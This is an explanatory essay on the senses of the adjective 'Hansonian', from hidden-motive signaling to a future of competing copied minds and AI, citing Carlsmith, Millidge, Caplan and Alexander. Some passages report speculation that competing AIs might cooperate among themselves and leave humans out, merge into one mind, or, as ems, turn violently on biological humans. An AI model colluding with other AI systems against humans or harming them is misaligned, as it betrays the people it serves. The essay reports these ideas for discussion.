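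Alexander challenged that order in his 2016 review on Slate Star Codex. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At 5 percent every twenty years, reaching human ability would take four centuries. But surveys of hundreds of researchers had generally put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Alexander added that engineers usually get a machine working before they understand the biology, as with the Wright brothers' first plane, which didn't flap its wings.

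Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and two recent talks on competition between minds focus on AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the first, "Can goodness compete?", in July 2025. He assumes humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers, and asks whether good values could survive anyway, for instance because people own AIs that compete on their behalf.

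Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers. In a wasteful race, everyone would be better off slowing down, so all have reason to make a deal. His example, a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone wanted, comes from Hanson's 1998 working paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". The harder case involves competitors he calls "locusts", who value growth and consumption for their own sake. If burning a galaxy gets them to the next one slightly sooner, they'll burn it, and nobody can persuade them that they would be better off stopping. A commenter on the talk thought locusts might do less damage than Carlsmith feared. They put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80 percent, and so expected locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the value of the future. Hanson's distant settlers also hold on to their oases because defence beats attack.

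Beren Millidge (2025) was more hopeful in a keynote that December. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so many species survive. Millidge argued that human kindness and fairness also evolved under competition, because groups whose members cooperate do better than people on their own. Competing AIs might develop something similar if they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated.

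Commenters pointed out that AIs could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. One also distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating for one's own benefit, since someone who cooperates only for the benefit will stop when it ends. A reply defending the talk conceded that the cooperation might not include humans. Evolution shows that competition can produce kindness, but not that competition would do so again among AIs, or that the kindness would extend to us.

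Millidge also raised the possibility that competition would bring about its own end. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land has to worry that the general will want to be pharaoh, but an AI could avoid this worry by sending a copy of itself. If that removes the usual limits on the size of empires, minds might merge until only one remained. Shulman had identified the same danger with copied people seventeen years earlier.

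Neither speaker calls this future "Hansonian", although Millidge names *The Age of Em* among the few works on a world of many competing AIs. So the idea has moved from ems to AI, but it's much less clear that the adjective has. Roko's 2023 title, "The Optimistic Hansonian Singularity", doesn't mention ems, and the word "optimistic" suggests that Roko expected readers to find a Hansonian singularity gloomy. The LessWrong comment from about 2025, the only known dated use in the Future sense from 2024 to 2026, describes only the competition. Both uses fit a meaning that no longer requires ems, but two uses are too few to establish that the meaning has changed.

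### Could governments limit the copying?

A government could ban unlicensed copying, or tax it heavily. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the em scenario, but he thinks it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. In 2008 he predicted that, without harsh worldwide enforcement, a ban would produce a huge black market. The better a limit on copying kept pay up, the more profitable it would be to break. In the invented example, if a limit kept pay at 60,000, anyone who broke it could make 58,000 a year from each illegal copy.

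In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, and a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their rivals. Suppose someone gives the first a 60 percent chance, and each of the others a 60 percent chance if those before it fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility that competition will decide the future has to be very confident about at least one of the three.

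Carlsmith worries that a power able to forbid locusts could also become tyrannical, or stop people from learning and experimenting. He still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of constraint on such competitors.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan objected to both the premise and its presentation on Econlib in June 2016. He doubted that simulated people would be conscious. He argued that if Hanson were neutral on that question, about half the book would have been about biological humans, and he estimated the actual share at about 2 percent. He also thought employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so ems would differ little from other AI and discussing their love lives was silly.

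Whether ems have feelings doesn't affect the wage argument, since a copy without feelings can still take someone's job, but it matters a great deal to whether the result would be good or bad. If ems feel nothing, their poverty hurts nobody. In that case, Caplan thought the scenario was "very bright", because biological humans would become immensely rich. He blamed Hanson's lurid wording for scaring readers.

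If ems have human psychology, however, Caplan expected them to turn on the humans. Ems running a thousand times faster than people would live through about forty generations in a calendar year, so even a 1 percent risk of violent conflict per generation would mean a yearly risk of about one in three. The humans would also be a tempting target, since they would own a lot and contribute nothing. Hanson's comparison of the humans to retirees is weaker here, because most workers expect to retire and ems can't expect to become biological humans.

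Caplan also insisted that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, technical and social bottlenecks. A commenter replied that ems need only hardware, electricity and connected space, and that doubling those monthly seemed reasonable. Yudkowsky, also in the comments, asked which bottleneck couldn't be doubled in a year with any amount of technology. Caplan named none in his list. Even if the economy took years to double, most of the scenario would hold, because competition between copies would still push pay down.

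### How bad would it be?

Many readers find the em world horrifying, but Hanson doesn't. He points out that near-subsistence incomes were normal for most humans before the industrial era and for almost all animals that have ever lived. Ems would be poor only in the sense of having little to spare. Trillions of them might find their lives worth living, and he thinks people as productive as ems tend to be happier. He asks readers to look at that world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. He is more neutral about the space frontier, which he says he is neither praising nor warning against.

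Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He worried most about what competition would do to the ems themselves. Employers who can adjust a mind could remove its interest in sex, keep it permanently focused as if on stimulants, or control its feelings of reward directly. An em that always wants only to do its job might report being perfectly happy. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and an economy with no people left, in which companies run by software trade only with one another.

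Hanson has a partial reply for ems, because he expects brains to remain too complicated to change much. He thinks ems might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting, but probably wouldn't lose any major human capacity completely. That reply doesn't apply to AI, because a company designing an AI has no human mind to preserve and can leave out whatever doesn't help with the work.

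## Deciding which sense a writer means

The noun after "Hansonian" often settles its meaning. When it doesn't, a reader can work through these steps and stop as soon as one gives a clear answer:

1. Look at the noun. "Explanation", "cynicism" and "motive" suggest the Explanation sense. "World", "scenario" and "singularity" suggest the Future sense.
2. Ask whether the claim is about the motives people have now or about a population that doesn't exist yet.
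3. Replace "Hansonian" with "hidden-motive", then with "competitive-future", and see which version agrees with the rest of the passage.
4. If neither does, look for a narrower meaning, such as Hanson's view of medicine or his way of writing.

Suppose a blogger writes that universities will face "some Hansonian competition". Neither the word "competition" nor the future tense shows which sense is meant, because both senses involve competition and students will still have hidden motives in the future. If the blogger goes on to say that students will collect ever more degrees to look clever, the hidden-motive sense fits. If the blogger predicts that copied software tutors will undercut one another until teaching pays only for their electricity, the competitive-future sense fits.

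Some real phrases are just as uninformative on their own. Caplan's "Hansonian heart of the matter", on Econlib, doesn't show which sense he means until the reader reaches the passage it introduces. In that passage, Hanson asks why even fellow economists want him to say whether people signal consciously, when most economics papers don't specify whether the behaviour they explain is conscious. The passage is about motives, so the "hidden-motive" sense fits rather than the "competitive-future" one.

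The table applies the steps to eight dated uses, including Caplan's complaint about "Hansonian thought" (Econlib, 2016) and the title of his post "The Hansonian Moralist" (Econlib, 2015).

| Date and place | Phrase | Clue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007, EconLog | "Hansonian view of medicine" | The post describes a trial of free medical care | Extra medicine does little for health |
| September 2013, LessWrong | "Hansonian fundamentalist" | This imaginary person thinks everyone wants only status | Explanation sense |
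| February 2015, Econlib | "Hansonian Moralist" | The post praises Hanson's moral arguments | Hanson himself |
| May 2016, Slate Star Codex | "Hansonian literary device" | A description of Hanson's prose follows | Hanson's way of writing |
| June 2016, Econlib | "Hansonian thought" | Caplan says readers need to know it in advance | Probably all of Hanson's ideas |
| November 2017, Econlib | "Hansonian heart of the matter" | The passage it introduces defends signaling | Explanation sense |
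| April 2023, Transhuman Axiology | "Optimistic Hansonian Singularity" | The noun is "Singularity" | Probably Future sense |
| About 2025, LessWrong | "Hansonian zero-slack Malthusian competition" | The comment is about long-run outcomes | Future sense |

The sense of Caplan's phrase "Hansonian thought" is uncertain because both substitutions work. Caplan had just complained that *The Age of Em* uses "conservatism" in an unusual way, and readers of that book might be unfamiliar with either Hanson's theory of motives or his forecasts. A list of the ideas they didn't know would show which sense he meant. If it resembled Alexander's Slate Star Codex list of Hanson's recurring concepts, Caplan meant Hanson's work as a whole.

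The meaning of "Hansonian" in Roko's title is less certain than it looks. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* dates the essay one day after a podcast called "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong with Robin Hanson", so the word might have meant "as Hanson expects, and Yudkowsky doesn't". A focus on copying and wages in the essay would confirm the Future sense, while a focus on how suddenly AI will arrive would suggest a different meaning.

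An undated LessWrong thread has a much clearer example of the Future sense: one commenter is "pretty skeptical about Hansonian ems". Another commenter mentions "this Go AI", which suggests the thread dates from early 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was in the news. If so, people were using the Future sense about seven years before Roko's essay.

### Gradual progress in AI

The other possible meaning of Roko's title comes from arguments about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from weaker than people to far stronger. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander looks back on the 2008 debate and illustrates Hanson's gradual view with gears leading to steam engines, which led to railways. A LessWrong commenter uses the adjective in this sense when saying that real AI progress has followed more of "a Hansonian path".

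The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has a table with rows for "Yudkowskian hard takeoff" and "Hansonian slow takeoff". The rows largely follow the two sides of the debate. They also differ in how much the world changes before AI reaches a critical level, with little change in the Yudkowskian row and a great deal in the Hansonian one.

This meaning is easy to confuse with the Future sense, because gradual progress shared among many projects would leave many competitors. But someone can expect gradual progress without expecting pay to fall to subsistence, for instance if they think governments will limit copying. A contrast with Yudkowsky, or a word like "takeoff" or "gradual", suggests the writer is talking about speed. Neither the comment nor the wiki page has a date, so it isn't clear when people began using the word this way.

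### Pre-rationality, the moralist and the literary device

On LessWrong, "Hansonian pre-rationality" refers to a standard Hanson proposed for beliefs. He argues that when people learn that something irrational shaped their beliefs, such as a religious upbringing or an inherited tendency to paranoia, they should come to agree with the versions of themselves who could have believed something else.

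The LessWrong post that explains this describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by mashing the number keys. The AI learns well from evidence, but its optimism still affects its view of anything it doesn't know. To use invented numbers, suppose it gives a new bridge design an 80 percent chance of working, but would have given it 40 percent if the programmer had hit different keys. The keys had nothing to do with bridges, so the AI has no more reason to trust the 80 than the 40. A pre-rational AI would give the same figure whichever keys the programmer hit, though this requirement alone doesn't determine the figure.

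Neither substitution makes sense here. The adjective just identifies whose definition the writer is using, much as "Gaussian" does in "Gaussian distribution". It also helps keep readers from taking "pre-rational" to mean "not yet rational".

Caplan's "Hansonian moralist" is Hanson himself. Caplan had often criticised Hanson's "dealism", which means looking for policies that get nearly everyone more of what they want instead of taking sides in moral disputes. On Econlib he complained that nobody accepts the deals Hanson proposes, and that Hanson is a bad salesman who goes out of his way to call people hypocrites. But he thought Hanson did very well as a moralist. In Caplan's view, Hanson had made original moral arguments, including one for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and had probably changed the moral convictions of hundreds of people, hundreds more than most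 moralists do. Caplan also thought Hanson was more honest than was useful to him.

Some of these arguments involve hidden motives. Commenters admired Hanson's writing on inequality, which argues that people talk most about the kinds of inequality that can justify grabbing things that are easy to grab. But "hidden-motive moralist" would be too narrow for what Caplan meant, because other arguments don't depend on hidden motives. For example, one commenter had thought it wrong to profit from bets on terrorism, but changed his mind after reading Hanson because such bets can produce less biased information.

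Hanson accepted the praise only in a loose sense. He wrote that most actions have some moral effect, so almost anyone who argues well about what to do would count as a good moralist. If "moralist" means someone who reasons from specifically moral premises, he didn't think he qualified.

The "Hansonian literary device", Hanson's habit of working through every consequence of a precise finding, is easier to misread because Alexander found it in a book about ems. In one of Alexander's examples on Slate Star Codex, Hanson cites research on the ages at which artists do their best work, roughly 46 to 52 for experimental painters and 24 to 34 for conceptual ones, and concludes that most working ems will be near their most productive age. Although the example concerns a competitive future, "Hansonian" here describes Hanson's way of writing, which he could also use on other subjects.

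### Hanson's other ideas, and other Hansons

Readers can learn little about the intended sense from the name alone, as an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. A writer there argued that thinkers tend to overrate their own "big idea". In Hanson's case, the writer focused on "grabby aliens", a theory in which expanding alien civilizations explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. When asked about signaling, the writer agreed that it would make sense to include it and said prediction markets could have been another example.

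Another commenter asked whether the ideas in *The Elephant in the Brain* counted, since people had discussed them widely before the book. The answer was that a big idea needn't be entirely original, as long as it is central to someone's worldview and they use it unusually often. Signaling easily meets that standard, but several of Hanson's other ideas might too. If one of these readers wrote about "a Hansonian universe", another could reasonably think the phrase referred to grabby aliens.

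Few of these ideas seem to be called "Hansonian". The forum post also mentioned futarchy, Hanson's proposal that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets judge which policies would raise it. No dated use of "Hansonian" for futarchy or prediction markets has turned up, perhaps because both already have convenient names. None has turned up either for Hanson's recent work on cultural drift, the worry that cultures are changing in harmful directions. On LessWrong, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* just uses his name.

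In philosophy of science, "Hansonian" can also refer to Norwood Russell Hanson, who wrote about how scientists' theories affect what they observe. *What Is Kuhn's Problem?* recommends looking at the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, "through a Hansonian lens", meaning N. R. Hanson's view that coming to see something differently in science is a rational process. A nearby mention of Kuhn is a good clue that a writer means this Hanson. The politics of Pauline Hanson, the Australian populist, is usually called "Hansonism", as in Fair Observer's *Australia's Own Brand of Radical Populism* (2019).

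### What connects the two main senses

Both main senses depend on competition. Hanson explains signaling as a habit selected by past competition. In Cowen's portrait, even our love of the arts may have evolved to show that we are caring and can handle complex symbols. Hanson also uses selection to predict our descendants' habits, asking which workers and habits will survive in the em economy, when employers can copy the most productive people.

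Hanson's work on culture also uses selection, but there he worries that there is too little of it. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture that dominates the world. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now hardly ever die, so harmful changes can last. If "Hansonian" meant "about selection", it would also cover this work and be even harder to interpret.

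The two main senses are still separate claims. Caplan based a book against much of education on signaling, yet he rejects much of the em forecast. Someone could just as consistently expect copied AIs to drive pay down and believe that students go to school to learn. The evidence differs too, because researchers can test today whether donors give less when nobody is watching but cannot yet observe an economy of ems.

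Competition produces waste in one sense of "Hansonian" and removes it in the other. Signalers spend money and effort on display, while ems and frontier colonists have almost nothing to spare. Both can be true because display can survive competition as long as it benefits the signaler, which it does when an audience can't see quality directly. Copying may make quality easier to see. An employer who hires the thousandth copy of a programmer already knows what the other 999 could do, so the new copy has little need to prove its ability, though it might still need to show that it is loyal.

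Cowen attributes a stronger claim to Hanson. He writes that Hanson imagines a world of uploads in which no one has to signal any more, because anyone can read anyone else's program. In 2007 a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that an upload's code would probably be impossible to understand, even for the upload. Hanson replied that "no more signaling" exaggerated his position, but that we could surely see more by looking inside others' brains. Under this much weaker claim, some signals would become unnecessary, but people would still have reason to signal whatever the code didn't reveal.

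### Advice for writers

A writer can save readers most of this work by stating the claim next to the adjective. For example, "a Hansonian view of universities" could mean several things, but adding "in which students pay mainly to prove they are clever" makes it clear even to someone who has never heard of Hanson.

With the Future sense, it also helps to say who ends up poor. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan quotes Hanson's prediction that most creatures recognisably descended from us will have "near subsistence consumption", while the few humans who aren't robots may keep a high standard of living. Caplan offers a "Hanson-English translation" in which humans go on living well above subsistence, while the intelligent machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to subsist. He says he and Hanson had come close to complete agreement, but Hanson's version sounds like a disaster and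 Caplan's like good news because only Hanson counts the machines among our descendants.

Writers also shouldn't credit Hanson with a view just because someone has called it Hansonian. The LessWrong commenter who invented the "Hansonian fundamentalist" said the character wasn't Hanson. Even people who know Hanson well can overstate his views. Cowen worked in the same department, yet Hanson corrected several claims in Cowen's portrait. For example, Cowen wrote that people signal to show they are fit mates, but Hanson pointed out that they also signal to allies and enemies.

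The takeoff wiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has a similar problem. In the row for "Hansonian slow takeoff", it gives "No?" for whether there would be an intelligence explosion. A note explains the question mark by quoting Hanson, who said he had doubted that a single AI system would outgrow the rest of the world but had never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's.
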